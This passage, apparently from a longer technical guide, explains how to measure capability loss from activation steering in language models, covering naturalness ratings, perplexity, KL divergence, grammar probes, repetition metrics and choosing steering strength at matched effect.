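This kind of repair can hide damage in an evaluation. If steering leads a model to leave out a word or mix up two constructions, a willing reader may mentally correct the error and rate the text as natural. A small change can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nothing to repair. "This mushroom is safe to eat" and "This mushroom is not safe to eat" differ by one word, and both are acceptable English.

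People can also miss an error when the words involved are far apart. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" is closer to it. This is called agreement attraction. Wellwood and colleagues list it among the cases in which people judge ungrammatical sentences acceptable, but they note that readers can easily find the error. The error in a comparative illusion is much harder to find, so rereading will catch only some of these errors.

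### Correct sentences that sound worse than broken ones

The sentence "The report that the intern who the director hired wrote was late" is grammatical, but most readers need several attempts to understand it. It means that the director hired the intern, the intern wrote the report, and the report was late. Linguists call this construction double centre-embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of a second, which sits in the middle of a third. *When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable* (Huang and Phillips, 2021) reviews experiments in which people judged such sentences strongly unacceptable.

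"The report that the intern who the director hired was late" is ungrammatical because "the intern" has no verb. But in English it tends to sound no worse than the correct version, which has "wrote" after "hired". Of two studies that Huang and Phillips compare, one found no significant difference between such versions and the other found the ungrammatical one more acceptable. Neither version gets high ratings, so the illusion is only that leaving out a necessary verb doesn't make the sentence seem worse.

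One explanation is limited memory: after three nouns in a row, readers should expect three verbs, but they forget one and don't notice that it's missing. Memory limits can't be the whole explanation, because speakers of French and Spanish show the same effect while speakers of German and Dutch generally don't. In seven reading experiments, Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) found that leaving out the middle verb made such sentences easier to read in English but harder in German. They suggest that readers adapt to the grammar of their language. German often puts verbs at the end of a clause, so its speakers get practice keeping track of them.

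Short sentences can cause similar trouble. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical if read as "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell", but most people take "raced" as the main verb and then can't fit "fell" into the sentence.

An intervention can therefore raise a naturalness rating by making the model write more simply, without improving its grammar. This could well happen under steering, since Ong and colleagues observed shifts between elaborate and terse replies. A higher fluency score under steering does not show that the model has become more capable, and its replies could even be less detailed.

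### Why naturalness is not truth

Ratings depend on several things besides grammar, including plausibility. In the experiments on missing verbs, people were more tolerant when the remaining nouns and verbs made sense together. Huang and Phillips describe a sentence about a novel, an author and a publishing company. Omitting one verb left the company firing the author, which is plausible. Omitting another seemed to leave the company typing, and people rated that version lower.

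Rare constructions may lower acceptability more than rare words do. Lau and colleagues observe that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, although people mention yaks much less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest a rare construction and length as possible reasons for the low ratings of their "Many students" control.

Sentence length itself had little influence on acceptability in the translation experiment. Its correlation with ratings on the four-point scale was −0.13, so it accounted for less than 2% of their variation. But none of the sentences had more than 25 words, and a chatbot's reply can be far longer.

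A researcher can't use a statement's plausibility to measure its truth, or the reverse. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" sounds natural but is false. "A day on Venus is longer than its year" sounds like a mistake, but it is true if a day means one full rotation of the planet. A rater who marks down implausible statements would penalise the true statement about Venus.

A naturalness rating also doesn't measure whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The sentence "All cats are mammals and some mammals are dogs, so some cats are dogs" is easy to read and has true premises, but the reasoning is invalid. Its absurd conclusion gives the reader a hint. A reader unfamiliar with the subject would get no such hint from "All the enzymes in this family bind zinc, and some proteins that bind zinc are toxic, so some of these enzymes are toxic," which is invalid for the same reason.

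A rater who sees only the reply, like AxBench's fluency judge, can't assess relevance. For example, such a rater can't tell whether "There are 29 days in February in a leap year" answers the question that was asked.

People can also misunderstand a well-formed sentence without noticing. Wellwood and colleagues mention an experiment in which 30% of respondents said yes to the question "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", even though a man who has a widow is dead. The question is grammatical and sounds normal, so we couldn't tell from a high naturalness rating whether someone had misunderstood it.

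### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2024) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, an understanding of the situation and a sense of what other people think and want. A model shows formal competence when it writes "The keys are on the table" instead of "The keys is on the table". It needs functional competence to work out from a story where the keys must be.

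The distinction comes from research on the human brain. Regions that respond strongly to language respond much less to arithmetic or logic puzzles, and some people who have lost most of their language after brain damage can still do sums and reason. Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models were very good at the formal side but unreliable at the functional side. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so that comparison is dated. But good language still doesn't prove good thinking, especially in a model altered after training.

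One objection is that faults of grammar are hard to separate from faults of meaning. Whether a comparative illusion sounds acceptable depends partly on whether an activity can happen more than once, which is a fact about the world. Lau and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to remove textbook examples with odd meanings and keep those with purely grammatical faults. They asked five native speakers with linguistic training to identify the odd ones, and agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained people can't agree on whether a fault lies in the meaning, a fluency judge told to ignore meaning probably won't do so consistently.

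The brain evidence also applies only weakly to artificial networks. Separate regions in people do not imply separate parts in a language model, where every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. An intervention might damage grammar and reasoning together, in which case a falling fluency score would be a useful warning, or it might damage only one. The distinction between formal and functional competence is not enough to predict which will happen in a given model, but it explains why a researcher has to test both kinds of competence.

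Functional competence is also broad, covering abilities as different as mental arithmetic and tact. These abilities need not change together, as Raj's larger losses on word problems than on multiple-choice tests suggest. A single "functional score" could hide such a difference, just as a fluency score can.

### Designing a rating study for steered text

Matched pairs are the most useful idea to borrow from linguistics. A rater can see a steered and an unsteered reply to the same prompt, without knowing which is which, and choose the more natural one. Sprouse and colleagues showed each pair in one order to half of the participants and in the opposite order to the rest, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out. Model replies are harder to match than linguists' sentences because they will differ in content and length as well as quality. Recording their lengths lets the researcher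 check whether raters simply chose the shorter reply. To measure how large the loss is, the researcher also needs a rating scale alongside the forced choice.

Fillers are items mixed in with the ones under study to make the purpose of the experiment harder to guess and to show raters the full range of quality. Wellwood and colleagues used three fillers for every test sentence in their first experiment. Half of the fillers were good and half bad, and about a third contained comparisons so that the illusions would not stand out. A steering study could mix in ordinary human answers and answers the researcher has deliberately damaged, for instance by changing a number or removing a "not". If raters give the damaged answers full marks, their ratings can't show that steering left the facts intact.

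Researchers can also use known items to identify careless raters. Lau and colleagues put an original English sentence into every group of five and rejected people who did not consistently rate the originals highly or who rated nearly everything highly. Only about 70% of raters passed on the yes/no and four-point tasks, and 43% on the slider, so a study without such checks may include a lot of noise.

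Several people should rate each text, partly because they use scales differently. Suppose one rater gives two unsteered replies 7 each and two steered replies 5 each, while another gives 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both prefer the unsteered replies. A common correction, which Sprouse and colleagues used, turns each rating into a z-score:

z = (rating − that rater's mean) / that rater's standard deviation

The first rater has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. After the correction, both give the unsteered replies +1 and the steered replies −1. The correction works only if each rater sees both steered and unsteered text. If one person rated all the steered replies and another all the unsteered ones, it would set both averages to zero and erase the effect of steering. Running one LLM judge several times does not replace having several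 raters, because every run can miss the same problems.

Raters also need a task that requires understanding the text. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Paape in which most participants chose "Get it" for comparative illusions, and some of them also chose "Incorrect". A single rating would have combined these two reactions. For a steered reply about a medicine, the rater might first write down what dose it recommends and for whom, then say whether this answers the user's question, and then rate how natural the reply sounds. The text has failed if three raters write down three different doses, even if it reads well. When they agree on the dose, the researcher can check it against a reliable source.

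## What perplexity and KL divergence can detect

Researchers can calculate perplexity and KL divergence from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, without raters, an LLM judge or correct answers. Both therefore take little enough compute to run at every steering strength. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, and KL divergence measures how much an intervention has changed the model's predictions. Neither measures whether a reply is true or a solution is right, except to the extent that this affects the probabilities.

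### Calculating perplexity

The model reads a text one token at a time, and the researcher records the probability it gave each token before seeing it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's cost, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

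If a model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their average loss is 1.04 nats, so their perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. A perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is computed from the average loss per token, so it is not comparable between models that split text differently. If a passage has a total loss of 100 nats under each of two models, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the perplexities are 2.72 and 2.30.

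### Who wrote the text, and who scores it

Researchers measure perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, they compare the steered and unsteered models' perplexity on the same human-written text. In the second, the steered model generates replies, and researchers measure the perplexity of those replies under the unsteered model or a different model.

Scoring a fixed text tests whether the steered model can still predict ordinary language. This takes grammar, vocabulary and some factual knowledge, such as which word follows "The capital of Australia is". The text is the same for every intervention, so any difference in score comes from the model. But the model always continues from the human writer's words rather than its own, so the test can't show one mistake leading to another or a reply getting stuck in a loop. The result also depends on the text. Encyclopedia articles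 may reveal little about arithmetic, and a model successfully steered to answer in French will probably assign lower probability to English text.

Scoring the steered model's own replies with another model can detect gibberish, because the other model will assign it a low probability. But steering changes the text being scored, so a reply may have high perplexity because it is broken or because it says something unusual in an unusual style, which may be what the steering was for.

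Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) scored replies this way in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered Llama 3.2 3B's answers to questions about climate towards one of four values, such as social justice. They then used the unsteered model to compute each answer's perplexity without the question, so being off topic couldn't raise its perplexity. On 50 questions, mean perplexity was 2.27 for unsteered answers, 2.48 with ordinary steering and 2.60 with a version that corrects for overlap between the steering vectors. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the same answers at 4.16, 3.98 and 4.00 out of 5.

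The difference between perplexity and fluency was clearer on a set of 100 questions. Adding a written instruction to emphasise the chosen value, on top of the corrected steering, raised median perplexity from 2.48 to 2.79, while fluency went from 3.97 to 4.01. One likely reason for the higher perplexity is the change in content, since the answers put much more emphasis on the chosen value.

The decoding method may also affect perplexity. Median perplexity was 2.32 for answers with the instruction but no steering, and 2.19 for answers with neither. But Pan and colleagues generated the prompted answers by sampling, which sometimes picks a less likely token. They generated the plain and steered answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely one. Sampling tends to raise perplexity by itself, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from the instruction.

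Fixed perplexity limits don't carry over between studies either. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) treat a perplexity above 2.0 as a sign that generation may have collapsed, but more than half of the unsteered answers about climate exceed that limit. Comparing steered replies with unsteered ones is safer, provided that the same model scores both sets.

### KL divergence

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens that could have come next. Both models read the same text up to some point. If P(v) is the unsteered model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the steered model's, then

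KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The unsteered model gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45, and steering swaps these numbers. The KL divergence is 0.55 × log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.55), which is about 0.02 nats. Although this divergence is tiny, steering changes the model's answer from A to B under greedy decoding.

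On another question, steering lowers the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.80. The divergence is 0.18 nats, nine times as large as on the first question, but the model still answers A. The size of a divergence therefore doesn't show whether the answer changed, or whether a change was for the worse. If B was the right answer to the first question, steering corrected a mistake.

The order of the two models in KL divergence matters too. Suppose the unsteered model, P, gives a sensible token a probability of 0.999 and a nonsensical one 0.001, while the steered model, Q, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. KL(P‖Q) is 0.10 nats, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37 nats. KL(Q‖P) is more sensitive when steering raises the probability of tokens that were very unlikely under the unsteered model. Studies should report which order they use.

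A reported figure is usually an average over many tokens and prompts. Two common and valid ways to compute it are to average each reply first and then average the replies, or to pool all the tokens. Suppose one reply has 10 tokens with an average divergence of 0.5 nats, and another has 190 tokens with an average of 0.01. Averaging the two replies gives 0.255 nats. Pooling all 200 tokens gives 0.035, about a seventh as much, because the long reply has 19 times the weight of the short one.

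The choice of text also matters. Both models must be evaluated on the same text, because a token-by-token comparison means little once their replies differ. That text can come from people, the unsteered model or the steered model. If it was sampled from the unsteered model's full probability distribution, the expected increase in loss per token under the steered model equals the average KL(P‖Q), so perplexity and KL divergence provide nearly the same information.

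KL divergence includes the intended effect of an intervention, so a large value on prompts that the intervention was meant to affect may mean that it worked. The measure is more useful on prompts where the intervention should do nothing. Someone steering a model to refuse dangerous requests could measure the divergence on recipes and homework questions. Even there, part of the divergence may come from harmless changes of wording, such as "In total" instead of "Altogether".

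### Why low probability doesn't mean bad grammar

Output perplexity would be easier to interpret if surprising sentences were usually ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why they often aren't. In their framework, the probability of a string of words depends on the message that someone wants to express and on whether they express it grammatically:

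P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the message is expressed grammatically and 0 if it is expressed with an error. The sum covers every message that could have produced the string, with or without an error.

Hu and colleagues then make some simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, errors are rare, and the chance of an error, ε, is roughly the same for every message. For a grammatical string s and a version s′ with one error, this leads to

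log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

The message sets the level for both strings, and the error lowers the second by a roughly fixed amount.

One example uses the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People rarely mention several moons, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

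For example, suppose the message about one moon is 100 times as likely as the message about several, and each message has a 2% chance of being written with the wrong verb form. "The moon emerge" is then about twice as likely as "The moons emerge", but only about a fiftieth as likely as "The moon emerges", which expresses the same message. Comparing probabilities identifies the grammatical sentence here only when both sentences express the same message.

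Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Most were minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence differ by one error and have nearly the same meaning.

The first prediction was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message. This held in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened when the sentences were less similar in meaning, as the framework also predicts.

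The second prediction was that the gap in log-probability within a pair would correlate with the gap in human acceptability ratings. The English test included the *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs from Sprouse and colleagues, and the Chinese test used examples from a syntax textbook. The two gaps were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation was weaker when the sentences in a pair were less similar, but the Chinese results showed no clear sign of this.

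The third was that probability might be poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when they aren't paired. Hu and colleagues measured separation by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 for GPT-2 or the much larger Llama 3 70B, with any of five ways of turning probabilities into a score. The same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs.

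One of the five scores was the mean log-probability per token, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does. It was among the best, along with a score that also corrects for word frequency. Even the better scores would rank a randomly chosen ungrammatical sentence above a randomly chosen grammatical one at least a quarter of the time.

Critics of this kind of test argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs pairs doesn't know the grammar. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with good knowledge of grammar would do poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that aren't paired, because its probabilities also have to reflect what people are likely to say. Whoever is right, a difference in probability between a steered and an unsteered reply doesn't isolate grammar, because the two replies are not a minimal pair and steering often aims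 to change the message.

The framework also suggests a better test of grammar. A researcher could have the steered model score many minimal pairs and, for each pair, subtract the incorrect sentence's log-probability from the correct one's. Because the two sentences convey nearly the same message, the difference largely reflects the model's penalty for the error. If the unsteered model favours the correct sentence by an average of 4 nats and the steered model by only 1, steering has probably weakened the model's grasp of grammar. Hu and colleagues tested only unmodified models, so it is unclear how much damage steering must do before this test detects it.

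### Grammar in the activations

A model's output probabilities mix grammar with meaning, but its activations may keep the two partly separate. Two studies looked for this separation using linear probes, simple classifiers that test which side of a boundary a model's activations fall on.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to distinguish 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books from damaged copies, made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. An LLM check of 5,000 pairs found that about 94% of the damaged sentences were ungrammatical. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probes outperformed probability on English grammar benchmarks, including CoLA, even though linguists' ungrammatical examples are very different from randomly damaged sentences.

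The probes did worse than probability when both sentences were grammatical but only one described a plausible event. We would expect this if the probes had learned something closer to grammar than to general likelihood. Their scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with the models' log-probabilities, from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with a simpler probe, the difference between the mean activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To check that the probe hadn't just learned which text is probable, they built some probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned probability should then have failed, but average accuracy dropped by at most 3.19 percentage points for any model.

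Li and Kim also tried their grammar probes on sentences that differed in qualities such as plausibility or truth. The probes succeeded in about 11% of these tests, compared with 56% when applied to other grammar tests. They concluded that the direction mostly represents grammar but also some general acceptability.

These results make it plausible that an intervention could change the content a model tends to produce while leaving its grammar intact, or the reverse. Neither study intervened on the activations, so the results don't show that steering has this effect. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use.

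Running a grammar probe on the steered model as it writes could give misleading scores. If the steering vector overlaps with the probe's direction, steering will move the score even when the text is no better or worse. It would be safer to have the unsteered model read the finished text and apply the probe to its activations. Both studies worked with single sentences, so the probes would first need testing on longer replies.

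### Repetitive text scores well

A more basic weakness of output perplexity is that it can fail to track coherence. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used several methods to push four models towards topics such as yoga and coffee. They then used Llama 3.1 8B both to compute the replies' perplexity and to rate their coherence. The coherence ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings but did not match the perplexities.

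Bhalla and colleagues suggest that repetition is the cause. Every method produced repetitive text at high strengths. One steered reply about a beginners' class kept repeating the word "initially", and another kept repeating the phrase "in the midst of the forest". After a word has appeared 20 times in a row, a model can predict it with confidence, so each further repeat adds almost nothing to the total loss.

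Suppose each token in a sensible 40-token reply has a probability of 0.4. The reply's perplexity is 2.5. Another reply starts with 10 tokens of the same probability, then repeats one word 30 times with a probability of 0.95 each time. Its perplexity is 1.3, so the useless reply gets the better score. As the steering strength rises, perplexity may therefore increase as the text becomes strange, then fall when the text starts repeating itself.

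Bhalla and colleagues considered their perplexity results uninformative and did not rely on them. In their work on personality, Izawa and colleagues also found that perplexity did not track coherence. Low perplexity is reassuring only if the researcher has also checked for repetition.

### Averages hide single errors

A single token may make an answer wrong. Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution to the ticket problem and gives the total as £36 instead of £42. If the scorer assigns the wrong number a probability about 20 times lower than the right one, the total loss increases by 3 nats. Averaged over 200 tokens, that is 0.015 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 1.5%, for example from 2.20 to 2.23. Perplexity rose about four times as much in percentage terms, from 2.19 to 2.32, for prompted answers about climate, which involved no steering.

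The error may raise perplexity even less than this if the unsteered model tends to make the same mistake, because it will then assign the wrong total a higher probability than the right one. Averaging over tokens also dilutes KL divergence. If steering swaps the probabilities of two candidate tokens, 0.55 and 0.45, at the position that decides the answer and changes nothing else in a 200-token text, the average divergence is 0.0001 nats.

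Whole replies can also disappear into an average. Suppose 99 replies cost 0.8 nats per token, and one reply of the same length is gibberish that costs 6. Three reasonable summaries give very different results:

| Summary | Unsteered, all 100 replies normal | Steered, one reply gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the replies' perplexities | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Exponential of the average cost over all tokens | 2.23 | 2.34 |
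| Mean of the replies' perplexities | 2.23 | 6.24 |

One bad reply does not show up in the median perplexity, but it raises the mean so much that it looks like general damage. Plotting the perplexity of every reply avoids both problems and shows which reply to read.

### Measures that fill some of the gaps

Averaging can hide large changes on a few tokens, so researchers should also look at tokens individually. They can list the tokens with the largest divergence, or report the 99th percentile and the maximum alongside the mean. The maximum tends to grow with the amount of text, so comparisons need the same number of tokens in each condition. It can also help to average separately over numbers, names and words such as "not". If steering adds 1 nat to the loss on every number, and numbers make up 1% of the tokens, perplexity over the whole text rises by only about 1%, while the average loss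 on numbers rises by the full 1 nat.

Worst-case figures still miss small shifts that change an answer, such as a drop in the top token's probability from 0.55 to 0.45. To catch these, the researcher can count how often the most likely token changes, especially at the position that determines the answer. This count will include harmless swaps between synonyms, so someone has to read a sample of the changes.

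Dang and Ngo report two measures of repetition alongside perplexity. One looks at repeated 4-grams, which are sequences of four consecutive tokens. A common version is the share of 4-grams that have already appeared in the text. A reply of one token repeated 20 times contains seventeen 4-grams, and all but the first are repeats, so it scores 16/17, or 94%. Ordinary prose of that length would usually score zero, although repetition can be appropriate in a song with a chorus or a table of results.

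The other measure is the gzip compression ratio, which is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. Gzip, a standard program for shrinking files, replaces repeated stretches of text with short references to their earlier appearance, so a low ratio is a warning sign of repetition. The ratio can reveal a repeated phrase or paragraph without the researcher choosing a sequence length in advance. Short texts shrink less than long ones, so the replies being compared should be of similar length.

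Perplexity and gzip compression ratio can each detect a failure that the other misses. Gibberish can get a high, healthy-looking compression ratio because random letters are very hard to compress, but its perplexity is also high, which reveals the problem. A loop can have low perplexity, so the compression ratio is needed to detect it. Dang and Ngo also check for characters from unexpected scripts, which catches a model that switches to another alphabet partway through an English reply.

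| What happens to the reply | Output perplexity | Repeated 4-grams | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets stuck in a loop | Often falls | Rise sharply | Falls |
| It turns into random gibberish | Rises sharply | Few | Often rises |
| It gives one wrong number | Barely changes | Barely change | Barely changes |
| It adopts an unusual tone, as intended | Often rises | Usually barely change | Usually barely changes |

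The kind of loss in the third row is the hardest to see in a fluency score, and none of these measures detects it reliably. A loss of truthfulness, which researchers have seen after ablating refusal, can be similarly hard to detect.

These measures are most useful for screening many settings before running tests that take more compute. If replies start to loop at some intervention strength, there is little point in testing that strength on a thousand mathematics problems. A jump in fixed-text perplexity or in KL divergence on unrelated prompts shows that the intervention affects more than intended, and the tokens with the largest changes suggest which abilities to test. If many of those tokens are digits, for example, arithmetic is a good ability to test early.

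## Choosing the strength and the comparison conditions

Researchers can screen out steering strengths α that produce loops or gibberish, but this still leaves a range of values at which the text looks normal. The loss of capability they report depends on which of those values they test and what they compare the steered model with.

### Why the cost at one strength says little

*Mind the Performance Gap* reports a 20-point drop in accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a single steering strength. According to its limitations section, weaker steering might have changed the behaviour with less loss of performance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual choice of α as ad hoc tuning, where too little has no real effect and too much degrades performance.

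The right α also depends on the model, and not only because activations are larger in some models than in others. Bhandari and Wade scaled their steering vectors to length one, so in their experiments α is simply the length of the push. When they steered the length of replies, the range in which nearly all replies still ended normally differed greatly between models:

| Model | Average length of the residual-stream vector | Values of α with few failed replies | Largest push in that range, as a share of the average length |
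|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | 50% |

Dividing the push by the average length of the vector, as Raj does, makes the numbers easier to compare, but the last column shows that the same percentage can affect two models differently. Qwen's replies began to fail at a push of only 22% (α = 60), a percentage that Llama handled easily.

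Side effects also tend to grow with strength. In Raj's experiments, the rank correlation between relative strength and how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text was 0.82, where 1 would mean that stronger steering always made prediction worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares many steering methods and finds that side effects generally increase as the target concept becomes more prominent in the replies. A method can therefore look harmless because the researcher used it too weakly to have any effect.

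### Sweeping the strength

A good approach is to test several strengths and record both the target effect and the loss of capability at each. A sensible series includes zero and, for steering, both positive and negative values. Strengths of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the average length of the model's activation vectors are reasonable to start with. For a steering vector of length one, α would range from about 0.5 to 7.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from about 20 to 320 in Gemma 2 9B. The researcher can then add finer steps below the strength at which replies start to fail.

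The most useful plot has the target effect on the horizontal axis and the capability loss on the vertical axis, with one point per strength, joined in order of strength. If two methods produce the same effect, the one with the lower point loses less capability. If the line turns back to the left, stronger steering is reducing the target effect while the capability loss continues to rise. It helps to label each point with its α and share of failed replies.

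Because α is no longer an axis, the plot can also compare methods whose strength is set in different ways. Some methods rotate the activation by an angle instead of adding a vector. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a common scale from 0° to 180° for rotation methods, but needs a separate coefficient, from −10 to 10, for the method that adds a vector. Even two rotations by the same angle may change behaviour by different amounts, so the comparison should use the measured effect.

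A researcher who wants a single setting can limit how much performance the model may lose, then choose the strength that has the largest effect within that limit. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four models, steering each behaviour in both directions, which gave 56 cases. A strength qualified only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss stayed within the limit on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. He then tested each chosen setting, unchanged, on new questions.

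| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength above zero | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

At the 1-point limit, the target effect held up in 23 of 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the rule tends to choose settings close to the limit, and a slightly different set of questions can push them over it. The reported capability loss should therefore be measured on different questions from those used to choose α.

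### Comparing costs at the same effect

Bhandari and Wade tested whether steering does more damage to a model when it is compressed. They compared versions of each model with weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. The same α might have a different steering effect in each version, so they compared the damage at settings where that effect was equal.

The experiments steered two behaviours, sentiment and reasoning length. For sentiment, a small classifier labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative. Reasoning length was the median number of tokens in replies that ended properly. Llama, Mistral and Qwen were tested on both behaviours, but Gemma was tested only on reasoning length because it needed a range of α roughly ten times as wide. Each combination of model, compression and behaviour had five runs, each with new examples for building the vector and new test questions, for a total of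 105 runs. Capability was tested on 200 GSM8K word problems.

Let E(α) be the target score at strength α, and let E_max be the score furthest from the unsteered one. The researchers set a target level part of the way there:

E* = E(0) + f × (E_max − E(0))

The strength at which the target score reaches E* is α*, and the cost is the loss in GSM8K accuracy at that strength:

iso-effect capability cost = cap(0) − cap(α*)

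The first setting was f = 0.5. If the 16-bit model then lost more than 0.10 in accuracy, f was lowered to 0.4 and then 0.3. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions had to reach the same E* as the 16-bit version, each at its own α*.

For sentiment, steering lowered the 16-bit models' accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05, which is two to five more wrong answers per hundred problems. Compressing the models to 8 bits barely changed this loss, and the result for 4 bits was inconclusive. The loss is small partly because the procedure lowers the target effect until the loss is at most 0.10. Most runs met this limit at f = 0.5, but some Llama and Mistral runs needed a lower fraction. The result therefore applies to half of the maximum effect or less, and stronger sentiment steering may reduce accuracy considerably more.

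Readers also need the unsteered score to interpret a drop in accuracy from steering. The drop was 0.08 smaller for the 4-bit version of Mistral than for the 16-bit version, but compression had already reduced the 4-bit version's unsteered accuracy from 0.544 to 0.351, so it had much less accuracy left to lose.

### When length steering collapses

Reasoning length behaved very differently. Qwen's median reply grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as α rose from 0 to 40. Above 40, replies approached the 2,048-token limit, and at higher strengths none ended properly. Steering for shorter replies worked even less well. The best reduction was about 30% in Llama and 12% in Gemma, and slightly stronger steering made the models return empty replies.

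The collapse distorted the calculation of E*. When every reply failed, the program recorded a length of zero. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma, zero was further from the unsteered length than any real effect, so it became E_max. With an unsteered length of 203 tokens, this put the halfway level at about 102 tokens, even though the steering was meant to make replies longer. The program found that level only by interpolating linearly between the last strength at which some replies succeeded and the first at which all of them failed.

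Bhandari and Wade compared the drop in GSM8K score across the 50 runs where they could measure it. The mean drop was 0.529 in runs where at least 30% of replies failed at a strength next to α*, and 0.080 in runs where fewer than 5% did. These were different runs, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. But empty and unfinished answers count as wrong, so a model that has collapsed loses nearly its whole score, whether or not its reasoning has deteriorated.

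To fix this, they excluded every strength at which more than 10% of the length-test replies failed, then found E_max and α* from the rest. They kept all the GSM8K scores, because a low score at a bad setting is still a valid measurement. After this correction, the costs for the 16-bit models were small: 0.006 for Qwen, 0.021 for Gemma and Llama, and 0.023 for Mistral. Llama's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, since its 8-bit version had a mean cost of 0.231 and the cost varied widely between runs.

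The researchers disclose that they devised this rule after seeing the problem. They had also used the old values of α* to choose the strengths at which to run GSM8K. For Qwen and Gemma, the new values were two to four steps from the nearest strength tested, so those costs are estimates that need new measurements. They could not give any cost for shortening, because every model collapsed before reaching even the lowest target level.

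### Finding α* in a small example

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards longer replies and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| α | Median length in tokens | Failed replies | Accuracy on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 212 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 228 | 0% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 252 | 2% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 280 | 6% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0 (all failed) | 100% | 0.00 |

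The 10% rule removes α = 10, which leaves 280 tokens as the maximum. With f = 0.5, the target level is 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 240 tokens. That is halfway between the lengths at α = 4 and α = 6, so α* = 5. Accuracy halfway between 0.88 and 0.84 is 0.86, a drop of 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. The researcher should then run the model at α = 5 to check the estimated length and accuracy.

If the researcher keeps α = 10, the score furthest from 200 tokens is zero and the target level becomes 100 tokens. A straight line from 280 tokens at α = 8 to zero at α = 10 crosses that level at α = 9.3. The estimated accuracy there is 0.28, a drop of 0.62, although the model was never run at that strength.

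Now suppose a second method can add at most 30 tokens before replies start to fail. At f = 0.5, it would add 15 tokens while the first method adds 40. For a fair comparison, both should add the same number of tokens, say 20. If the application needs 40, the second method can't deliver it, and the researcher should report that instead of a cost.

### Fixing one strength in advance

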